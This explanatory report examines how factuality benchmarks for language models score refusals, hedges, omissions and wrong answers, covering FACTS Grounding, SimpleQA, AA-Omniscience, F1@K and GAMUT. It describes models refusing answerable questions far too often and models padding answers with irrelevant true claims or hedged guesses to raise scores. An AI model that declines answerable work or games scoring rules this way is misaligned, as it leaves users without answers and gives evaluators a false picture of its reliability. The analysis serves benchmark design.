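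That second-hand figure needs some caution because the Aggregate Digest also ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first for the whole suite with 67.71%, although Gemini 3 Pro had scored 68.8% in December. The two rankings may therefore not cover the same models or test runs. They are also out of date, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists newer models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

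Readers should also check which version of the benchmark a score comes from. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 06-05 at 87.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second version. Google released the preview in June 2025, six months before the second version came out, so the higher score almost certainly comes from the original judges. The gap is probably due much more to the second version's stricter judges than to any change in the model.

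### What to publish with the score

An adjusted score on its own doesn't show whether a model made things up or avoided the question. Evaluators can fix this by publishing a few more numbers, nearly all of which they already have:

- **The four counts for each model and each grounding judge.** In the 100-response example these are 70, 10, 15 and 5. Readers can use them to calculate the unadjusted score, the adjusted score and the share of responses that were ineligible. Separate counts for each judge would also expose anomalies like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
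- **The number of responses that each judge flagged, and how often the judges agreed.** This shows whether one lenient judge is deciding most cases, and lets readers see what another rule would have done.
- **The rule for combining verdicts, the exact judge versions, the prompts and any baseline responses.** A change in any of these can move scores when the models themselves haven't changed.
- **The panel's catch rate and false-flag rate on human-labelled responses.** Error rates for individual judges aren't enough, because the panel's rates depend on how far their mistakes overlap.
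- **A sample of disqualified responses with the judges' explanations.** These can come from the public half of a benchmark, so that the private prompts stay private.
- **A confidence interval for the difference between closely ranked models.** The evaluator should calculate it from the prompts on which the two models got different results, since separate intervals ignore the fact that both answered the same prompts.

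The short version for the example model would be "70% adjusted, 80% unadjusted, 15% ineligible, of which two thirds were grounded." A second model with the same adjusted score might score 71% unadjusted, with only 2% of its responses ineligible. The first model's developer should look at why it avoids so many questions, while the second's should work on reducing unsupported claims.

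## Scoring refusals, hedges and answers without claims

When ineligible responses count as inaccurate, an honest "I don't know" gets the same zero as an invented answer. That is reasonable if the model could have answered correctly, but sometimes declining is the right response. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to prompt models to abstain, separates two kinds of case, which need different scoring rules. In the first, the question is unanswerable, unsupported by the evidence or too unclear to answer, so any good response would decline. In the second, the question has a checkable answer, but the model being tested lacks the knowledge to give it.

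### When the document does not say

Suppose the company report mentions the plant closure but not its cost, and the user asks, "How much did the plant closure cost?" The model replies, "The report doesn't say how much the closure cost," which is the best possible response. But a judge that follows the FACTS prompt and is given the request but not the report would list one very important instruction, to give the cost, and find that the response doesn't meet it. The judge would probably return "Major Issue(s)", which makes the response ineligible. The consensus rule does little to prevent this, because none of the judges on the panel has the report.

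If the report instead puts the cost at $12 million, the same reply is false and gives the user no useful information. The request and response are identical in both cases, so a judge that sees only these can't tell the cases apart, however capable it is.

This is tolerable in FACTS Grounding because its requests are supposed to be answerable. Cheng and colleagues describe each request as one that a model can address using the document. The rationale they print for rejecting the vague revenue answer also depends on the request being answerable, since it states only that specific reasons "would likely be in the document".

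The assumption fails in a retrieval system, where the search step often returns passages that don't contain the answer. Suppose such a system gets 1,000 questions and the search fails on 200 of them. Two models each answer 640 of the other 800 correctly. On the 200 failures, one model always reports that the passages lack the answer, and the other always invents one. With an eligibility judge that rejects every non-answer, both models score 64%. If justified abstentions earn full credit, the model that abstains scores 84%.

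The simplest repair is to add a sentence to the eligibility prompt: "A response is also eligible if it states openly that the document doesn't contain the information requested." The grounding judge, which has the document, then checks whether that statement is true. The grounding prompt should also state that a claim about what the document lacks needs checking like any other. A response passes the FACTS grounding check if its claims are supported or "do not require grounding", and the original judge instructions put disclaimers in the exempt group. Without that added instruction, a judge could easily treat "The report doesn't say" as a disclaimer, and a model that gave this reply to everything would get full marks.

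It is safer to have a person label each request in advance as answerable or unanswerable from its document. In a retrieval system, the label has to apply to the question and the retrieved passages together, because a different search could make an unanswerable question answerable. Requests with several parts need a label for each part. For example, if a request asks for two reasons revenue fell and for the costs, but the report gives only the reasons, the right response names the reasons and adds that the costs are missing.

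### Three labels for short answers

When there is no document, the evaluator can't tell directly whether a model knows the answer. Benchmarks of short factual questions get around this by giving non-answers a label of their own. The standard scheme comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built at OpenAI. A judge model compares each response with a reference answer and chooses one of three labels:

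- **Correct:** the response fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- **Not attempted:** the response doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

Hedging alone doesn't change the label. If the question is who Barack Obama's children are, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct. A response that offers several pairs of names is incorrect, even if one pair is right. Answering only "Malia" is also incorrect, but naming Malia and expressing uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted.

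Vague answers get the same label as refusals. If a paper has 120,000 citations, "more than 50k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) follows the same scheme and explicitly gives this label to answers too vague to make a factual claim. This is harmless for short questions, since neither response gives the user the fact. For long answers, the evaluator should label the two separately, because a user can recognise a refusal at once but may mistake a vague paragraph for an answer.

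The judge's task is also much easier here than in an eligibility check. Wei and colleagues informally checked 300 graded responses, 100 per label, and disagreed with the judge on only two.

### What the formulas reward

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted. SimpleQA's three metrics are

accuracy = c / (c + i + n),

attempted accuracy = c / (c + i),

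F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n),

where F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two.

In FACTS Parametric, the trivia benchmark in the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues use the same metrics and add a fourth label, "unknown", for cases where the judge can't tell whether a response matches the reference. GPT-5 mini had an accuracy of 16.0% and declined 67.6% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, that is 160 right, 676 declined and about 164 wrong. Its attempted accuracy is 160 / 324, or 49.4%, close to the published 49.6%. Its F1 is 320 / 1,324, or 24.2%.

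The "wrong" column in the table covers every answer that was neither right nor declined, including any labelled "unknown". The last column is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7% | 24.7 |
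| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 64.3% | 5.1% | 32.3% | 31.4% | −33.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 24.2% | −0.4 |

o3's accuracy is 1.3 points higher than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 gave 10.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, which accuracy doesn't measure. GPT-5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least 13% as much harm as a right answer does good (1.3 / 10.1 ≈ 0.13).

The metrics disagree because each one sets a different bar for when a model should answer:

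| Metric | Answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F1 | Half the model's current F1 |
| Attempted accuracy | The model's current attempted accuracy |
| Right minus k times wrong | k / (k + 1) |

A model can raise its attempted accuracy by answering only the questions it is most likely to get right. A model that answers one question out of a thousand and gets it right scores 100%.

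F1 favours guessing. Wei and colleagues warn that it encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the actual threshold is lower. One more guess with probability p of being right raises F1 if p is greater than c / (2c + 2i + n + 1), which is almost exactly half the current F1. For GPT-5 mini, that is 12%. If it had guessed on all 676 questions it declined and got 15% of them right, its F1 would have risen from 24% to 26%, while its wrong answers would have increased from 164 to about 739.

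### The case against giving abstentions nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, make the main argument against scoring abstentions as failures. They compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess can only help, so a student who wants a high mark never leaves a blank. Likewise, a model that admits when it is unsure scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Developers optimise their models for such tests, so the researchers argue that the tests help hallucinations persist.

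Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give a response either full marks or nothing, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge to grade responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They therefore doubt that more hallucination tests would help while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

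OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same work, compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

The argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on a multiple-choice test, a random pick beats abstaining even if the model knows nothing. On open questions, a guess helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. The argument shows that the scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from those rewards.

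A benchmark with an eligibility check can discourage models from admitting uncertainty. On FACTS Grounding, a refusal that the panel flags scores as low as an invented answer, so a developer who trains a model to do well on the benchmark has no reason to teach it to admit when it can't find something. Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails to turn up a confident answer.

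### Penalties with a stated threshold

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.)

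Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state it, as exam papers with negative marking do. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers when it is 60% confident and one that answers only at 90% may both be well calibrated, and which one scores higher depends on the penalty the evaluator chose. A stated threshold also lets the evaluator test calibration. The evaluator can run the same questions at 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises and whether its accuracy on the questions it attempts stays above the threshold. In an abstract of the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

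A hidden penalty is still useful for measuring how products behave as shipped. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval products at +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The products get ordinary questions that don't mention this rule. A company choosing a product for its staff would want to know how it behaves under these conditions, since the staff won't add a confidence threshold to every question.

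Penalties don't suit long answers scored under a whole-response rule. The model in the earlier example, which writes thirty claims at 98% accuracy each, gives a flawless answer only about 55% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point, its expected score is 0.09. With a penalty of 3, it is −0.82, so the model would do better to refuse, even though almost everything it writes is true. Evaluators who want to penalize errors in long answers should apply the penalty to each wrong claim or keep it small.

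### A current benchmark with a penalty

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deducts a full point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version as 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, which models answer without any tools. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

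where partly correct answers and abstentions count only in the total. A penalty of 1 means that answering pays above 50% confidence. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong, but it states neither the penalty nor the threshold.

A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models at launch, because only three scored above zero and the best got 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to half a point. No model came close to refusing everything. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

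Refusing everything would no longer get a model near the top. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis reports that 11% of Carbon's responses that weren't correct were wrong, and the rest were partial or declined. Given its score, Carbon must get about 59% right and 5% wrong. If a wrong answer lost half a point instead of a full point, Fable would score about 57 and Carbon about 56. The ranking of the top models therefore depends on a penalty that Artificial Analysis chose and didn't tell the models about.

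Artificial Analysis calls that 11% the hallucination rate. It shouldn't be used alone to rank models, because a model that always declines gets a perfect 0%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from September 2026, which used the older question set, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but wasn't among the top three for accuracy or overall score.

How a grader treats hedges matters more when wrong answers lose points. One of the AA-Omniscience grader's printed examples is a question about who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The sample answer is an admission of ignorance followed by two possible names, Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet. AA-Omniscience counts this response as not attempted and gives it 0 points. SimpleQA's rules would probably make it incorrect because it includes a wrong name. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, a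 model can offer guesses without losing points as long as the response starts with an admission of ignorance.

### Finding abstentions that were not needed

A score that does not penalize abstentions needs a second measure to identify models that decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Nearly all of the difference came from Llama declining more often, which did not leave it with fewer correct answers than Gemma. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and the study warns that declining this often severely limits a model's usefulness.

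An evaluator can find out whether a model could have answered a question by asking the same question several times. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses this method for retrieval systems, calculating the share of correct answers among the responses that weren't "I don't know". Suppose a model declines four times out of ten and answers correctly in five of the other six. It can evidently answer the question most of the time, so the four abstentions were probably unnecessary. The method can't assess a question that the model declines every time, because there are no answers to check.

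### Long answers with no claims

When a long answer contains no claims, its factual precision is 0/0, and the evaluator has to score it as zero, score it as one or leave it out, as FActScore does with refusals. Because FActScore also reports the share of prompts each system answered, readers can work out what the other two rules would have given. These are the figures for the three systems in the original 2023 study:

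| System | Declined | Refusals left out | Refusals score 0 | Refusals score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 42.8% |

The order stays the same, but ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT is 16 points if refusals are left out, 8 if they score zero and 21 if they score one. Leaving refusals out also means the systems' averages cover different prompts. If one system declined prompts about obscure people and another didn't, the evaluator should also compare them on the prompts that both answered.

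FACTS Grounding in effect gives these responses a score of one and relies on the eligibility check to change it to zero. This is risky with a panel that misses most ineligible responses.

A response can also have no extracted claims without being a refusal. The model may ask which year's third quarter the user means, which is helpful if the report covers two years but evasive if it covers only one. The request to the model may have failed and returned nothing. Or the extraction software may have missed the claims in the response, so the evaluator should read a sample of responses with no extracted claims before scoring any of them.

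### Which treatment to use

The right treatment depends on whether an answer was available and what the score is for.

| Situation | Treatment | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence lacks the answer and the response says so | Score one | A person has labelled the request unanswerable, or the grounding judge has checked the statement against the document |
| The request is ambiguous and the response asks what the user means | Score one | A person has labelled the request ambiguous |
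| The document has the answer and the response refuses or is vague | Score zero | The requests are known to be answerable, as in FACTS Grounding |
| A short question with no document, and the model says it doesn't know | Score zero and deduct points for wrong answers | The prompt states the penalty, or the aim is to measure default behaviour |
| Any refusal, when the aim is to measure how reliable the given answers are | Leave out | The report gives the share of prompts answered beside the score, and nobody ranks models on the score alone |
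| A failed request or failed claim extraction | Run it again | If it keeps failing, leave it out and publish the number of such cases |

Until the check for evasive answers is more accurate, they should score zero, even where wrong answers lose points, and the report should count them separately from open refusals. If evasive answers were penalized, an unsure model would score better by openly saying it is unsure. But with judges as unreliable as the 2024 panel, a penalty would do more harm than good, because each good answer wrongly flagged as evasive would lose its own point and be penalized as well.

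## Measuring how much of the answer is there

An eligibility check gives a barely adequate answer the same label as a complete one. Suppose a user asks for six figures from a company's quarterly report: revenue, profit, spending, debt, staff numbers and planned investment. One model gives only the first two, both correctly. A judge that follows the FACTS prompt could treat the omissions as a minor issue, so the response may pass. The evaluator then scores it on those two figures alone. Another model gives all six but gets the debt wrong, so it can score lower despite giving more correct figures.

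| Response | Eligible? | Factual precision | Whole-response rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two figures, both right | Possibly | 100% | Passes | 2/6 = 33% |
| Six figures, one wrong | Yes | 83% | Fails | 5/6 = 83% |

Many users would prefer the second answer, but it scores higher only on coverage. To measure coverage, the evaluator needs some idea of what a full answer contains. The evaluator can set a target number of facts with little work. Listing the facts a full answer should include is more accurate but usually takes much more work.

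### A target number of claims

*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from SimpleQA's) introduced the best-known target-based score, F1@K, along with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts, such as a request for an overview of the International Monetary Fund, on 38 topics. The paper's evaluator, SAFE, uses a language model to split a response into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, drop irrelevant ones and check the rest with web searches. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72.0% of 16,011 claims from FActScore's biographies. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE's verdict was judged correct four times as often as the annotators'. SAFE also cost a twentieth as much as the annotators.

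Let S be the number of supported claims in a response, N the number of unsupported ones and K the number of supported claims the evaluator wants. Then

precision = S / (S + N),

recall = min(S / K, 1),

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if S is 0. With K set to 64, for example:

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true claim | 100% | 2% | 0.03 |
| 10 true claims | 100% | 16% | 0.27 |
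| 45 true claims, 5 false | 90% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 64 true claims, 64 false | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

An answer that gives a single safe fact gets a perfect score for precision but a very low F1@K. This also happens with real models. Amatya and colleagues re-ran several training methods, and one of them, FAITH, produced a model that answered requests for biographies in about one word. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but its F1@K was only about 0.04.

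The last row of the table is less reassuring, because a response that is half false scores far higher than one with ten claims, all true. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 at K = 7. Those figures match a response with six supported claims and eight unsupported ones.

Recall in this formula only counts true claims, so any 64 of them give full recall, even if they aren't the ones the user needed. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defends this shortcut by arguing that nobody can define the complete set of facts expected in open-ended writing.

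### Choosing the target

In the earlier revenue example, the concise full answer, "A six-week plant closure and a rival's price cut", and the evasive one, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", each make two true claims. Both score 0.06 with K = 64 and 1 with K = 2, and no value of K gives them different scores. F1@K therefore suits requests for a long survey of a topic, like those in LongFact, but not questions that have short complete answers.

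Long answers also need different targets for different subjects. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) set the target, K, separately for each type of request, using the median number of claims in responses from all the models they tested. K ranged from 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, to 32 for LongFact.

The VeriScore metric also narrows what counts as a claim to verifiable statements about events and states, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. This affects recall because carelessly splitting text into claims inflates S. In one example, SAFE's method turned a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims in 93% of 360 comparisons, although the comparison left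 out SAFE's relevance step.

When K is a median, it depends on which models are in the pool. Amatya and colleagues re-scored the same biographies with values of K taken from different pools. One pool included five variants of the FAITH model, and their very short answers lowered the median to 5.

| F1@K for the same biographies | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama model | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
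| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

Going from K = 20 to K = 5 more than triples FAITH's score, so a developer could raise a terse model's score by adding more terse models to the pool, which lowers K. The six models ranked the same at every K, and Wei, Yang and colleagues also report fairly stable rankings once K is large enough. But absolute scores changed by more than 0.1, so F1@K scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same K.

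Papers don't always define the target, K, the same way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead of extracted claims. Suppose a typical response makes 24 claims and 12 of them are supported. It scores 0.50 if K is 24 and 0.67 if K is 12.

A length penalty is a simpler way to discourage short answers. FActScore's released code includes one that lowers the score of a response with few claims, so anyone comparing FActScores should check whether it was on and which threshold it used. Suppose an evaluator multiplies precision by T/10 for responses with fewer than ten claims. If S of a response's T claims are true, its score is S/T × T/10, or S/10. A single true claim then scores 0.1, as intended, but adding false claims doesn't lower the score until the response has more than ten claims. The penalty has no effect on responses with ten or more claims, so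 a ten-claim answer scores as well as an equally accurate fifty-claim one.

### The new incentive to pad

F1@K encourages a model to add claims it is unsure about. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K).

Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above S / (S + N + K), which is half the current score. For the response with 45 true claims and 5 false ones, that threshold is 39%. If the model adds 14 claims that are each 50% likely to be true, the response will have, on average, 52 true claims and 12 false ones. Its score rises from 0.79 to 0.81, although it has more than twice as many errors.

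Once a response has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further, so a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far. A higher K delays this point and so encourages guessing for longer.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs, and say it is debatable whether longer responses are always better. In their results, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 16 sentences per response and a VeriScore of 56.0, while the November version averaged about 9 sentences and 43.5. They attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter responses, which reduced recall.

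Padding can also raise a factuality score without risking errors. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies from each method that answered at length. One model, asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about such a person, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and take account of the climate and the soil. VeriScore counted these claims as supported. The figures published for this response imply at least 13 supported claims and almost no unsupported ones. With K = 20, the response would score about 0.79 or more, over twice the untrained model's average of 0.37.

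An eligibility judge should catch this response, because it contains nothing about the person the user asked about. SAFE's relevance step is also meant to remove off-topic claims, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore partly because it removed valid claims too.

### Facts that people mark as essential

The evaluator can use a list of reference facts to check whether a response contains what the user needed. If the list for the revenue question contains the plant closure and the price cut, the concise answer covers 2 of 2 and the evasive answer covers 0 of 2.

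FACTS Multimodal, the benchmark of questions about images, works this way for about 1,500 questions. Its lists include both essential and non-essential facts, but the coverage verdict depends only on the essential ones. To pass the no-contradiction verdict, a response must not contradict any listed fact, common knowledge or the image. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both verdicts.

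In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks what a locomotive is and when it was introduced. The response identifies the locomotive but gives the wrong year, so it covers one of the two essential facts and also contains a contradiction. Another response covers all four essential facts about a mural but fails because it gets the position and colour of the artist's name wrong.

The last column of this table is the no-contradiction rate minus the accuracy. This is the share of responses that contain no contradictions but leave out too much, so it approximates the evasion rate.

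| Model | No contradictions | Covers the essential facts | Both | No contradictions, but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% | 11.2% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 57.8% | 25.7% | 6.3% |

GPT-5 mini has the best no-contradiction rate of the 15 models but ranks only fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves out less and ranks first. The accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the exact order near the top is uncertain. The difference in the last column is much larger.

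To test the coverage judge, Cheng and colleagues had people mark which essential facts each response contained, then compared the resulting percentages with the judge's. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, was 0.64. If both sets were roughly bell-shaped, the judge and the people would agree on which of two responses was more complete about 73% of the time. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response was complete enough had a macro-F1 of 72.3%. It rejected over a third of the responses that people accepted, so some responses in the last column are probably complete enough.

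The 0.5 threshold for those verdicts also brings back the original problem, because a response with four of a question's six essential facts gets the same verdict as a response with all six. Evaluators who have the percentages should also publish the average percentages.

### Lists built from search results

Writing a list for every request takes time, so some researchers automate it. *Beyond Precision*, a study from April 2026, retrieves documents for each request, has a language model extract facts from them, and merges duplicates. A judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. Both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and

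importance = α × relevance + β × salience,

where α and β are weights. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the response covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for the revenue question has three facts, and α and β are both 1:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-week plant closure cut revenue | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
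| A rival's price cut reduced revenue | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| The company will open two plants next year | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

An answer that mentions only the closure has an unweighted recall of 33%, and so does an answer that mentions only the new plants. With weights, the first answer's recall is 2.00 / 4.25, or 47%, and the second's is 12%.

The study tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from another long-answer dataset, LongForm. Its conclusion that models are much better at precision than at recall holds for biographies and LongForm, where recall was at most 10.9%. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 42.6% recall and 38.6% precision.

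Longer answers did not always cover more of the reference facts. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. GPT-4o-mini nearly matched that recall with 5.2 claims per reference fact. The study also found that models cover the most important facts more reliably than the full list.

The absolute numbers are hard to trust. Biography precision was between 6% and 14%, although Min and colleagues measured 58.3% for ChatGPT in 2023. Most of the failed claims were missing from the retrieved passages rather than contradicted by them, so thin search results may explain much of the difference. The recall figures are also a problem because the model was prompted to choose facts that give new insights or are unusual, but a good short biography mostly needs ordinary ones. The study doesn't report that anyone checked these lists of facts.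 An evaluator who builds lists this way should have someone read a few dozen before relying on the scores.

### Lists taken from complete data

In a few domains, software can derive every relevant fact from structured data. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) does this with timing data from 157 Formula 1 races. For a question about a driver's tyre strategy, the relevant facts are the number of pit stops, the lap of each stop, the tyre changes and the finishing position. The full benchmark has 7,253 questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and Santillana compared six commercial and open models on a sample of 207.

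| Model | English precision | English recall | Portuguese precision | Portuguese recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Santillana's main example is Grok in Portuguese, which ranks first for precision and last on the combined score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both rankings are close, with Grok's precision only 0.001 above GPT-5.5's and the bottom four models within 0.02 of each other on the combined score. Recall differs much more. In Portuguese, Claude covers 84% of the facts and Grok 46%, a gap that precision alone doesn't show. In English, DeepSeek has the lowest precision of the six models but the third-best combined score.

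A smaller test on weather forecasts gave similar results. Grok was the most precise model in English, at 0.945, but covered only 51% of the facts in the weather record. DeepSeek was the least precise, at 0.864, but covered 85%.

To check whether coverage was low only because the models hadn't been asked for more, Santillana repeated the English test with five of them, this time instructing them to state every fact the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

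| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, prompt to cover everything |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Santillana concludes that the prompt doesn't cause the low coverage. The evidence is weak, because most of the fall in mean coverage comes from Grok. Without Grok, the mean goes from about 0.55 to 0.52, and two of the remaining four models improve by around 0.1. Precision stayed level or rose for all five models, which is surprising if they were writing longer and riskier answers.

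A technical fault could also lower recall without affecting precision. Santillana warns that failed claim extractions can silently score zero, which reversed a ranking in the study until a re-run fixed it. A reasoning model also needed a larger output limit because its internal reasoning was cutting off its answers. Santillana doesn't link either problem to Grok's result, but reading a few of Grok's responses would show whether the model had really left the facts out, and evaluators should make the same check whenever recall collapses after a change of prompt.

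Even with complete data, Santillana's software checks only certain types of fact, so it can't catch inventions of other kinds. In one case, a model named a driver who didn't appear in the data and credited him with a swing in the title race, yet the response got a perfect precision score. Santillana also has no human labels for comparison. The automatic scores correlated at 0.55 with those of a separate judge model.

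### Open-ended questions and the price of a mistake

Some questions have no fixed list of required facts. If a user asks for examples of dishes that use an ingredient, two good answers may have no dish in common. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* describes how GAMUT, a benchmark that Meta released in 2026, grades such questions with a "flexible list". If the list has seven acceptable dishes, the main check is whether the response names at least two, and seven less important checks each give credit for one of the dishes. For processes, further checks cover the order of the steps.

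GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and an average of 15 checks per question. Each check belongs to one of three tiers: critical content, valuable additions and background. These tiers make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. For each check, a judge decides whether the response meets it (M), partly meets it (P), misses it (S) or contradicts it (C). The score for a tier is

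(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C),

with the letters standing for the number of checks that got each verdict.

Suppose the request for six company figures has six critical checks and nothing else:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Vague, with no figures | 0 |
| Two right, four missing | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Five right, one wrong | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Five right, one missing | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| All six wrong | −1 |

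An evasive answer scores above a completely false one but below any partial answer that contains no errors. In this example, one mistake lowers the score more than two omissions do. Guessing a missing figure raises the expected score only if the guess has more than about a 63% to 71% chance of being right, depending on how many other figures are already correct. With F1@K, the threshold for adding a claim is at most 50% until the response reaches the target.

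The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. The weakest, Llama 3.2 11B, missed 68.3% and contradicted 8.3%. Omissions far outnumber contradictions, but some omissions happen because the model doesn't recognise what is in the photograph. When the question named the subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%, and GPT-4o's rose from 34.2% to 56.5%.

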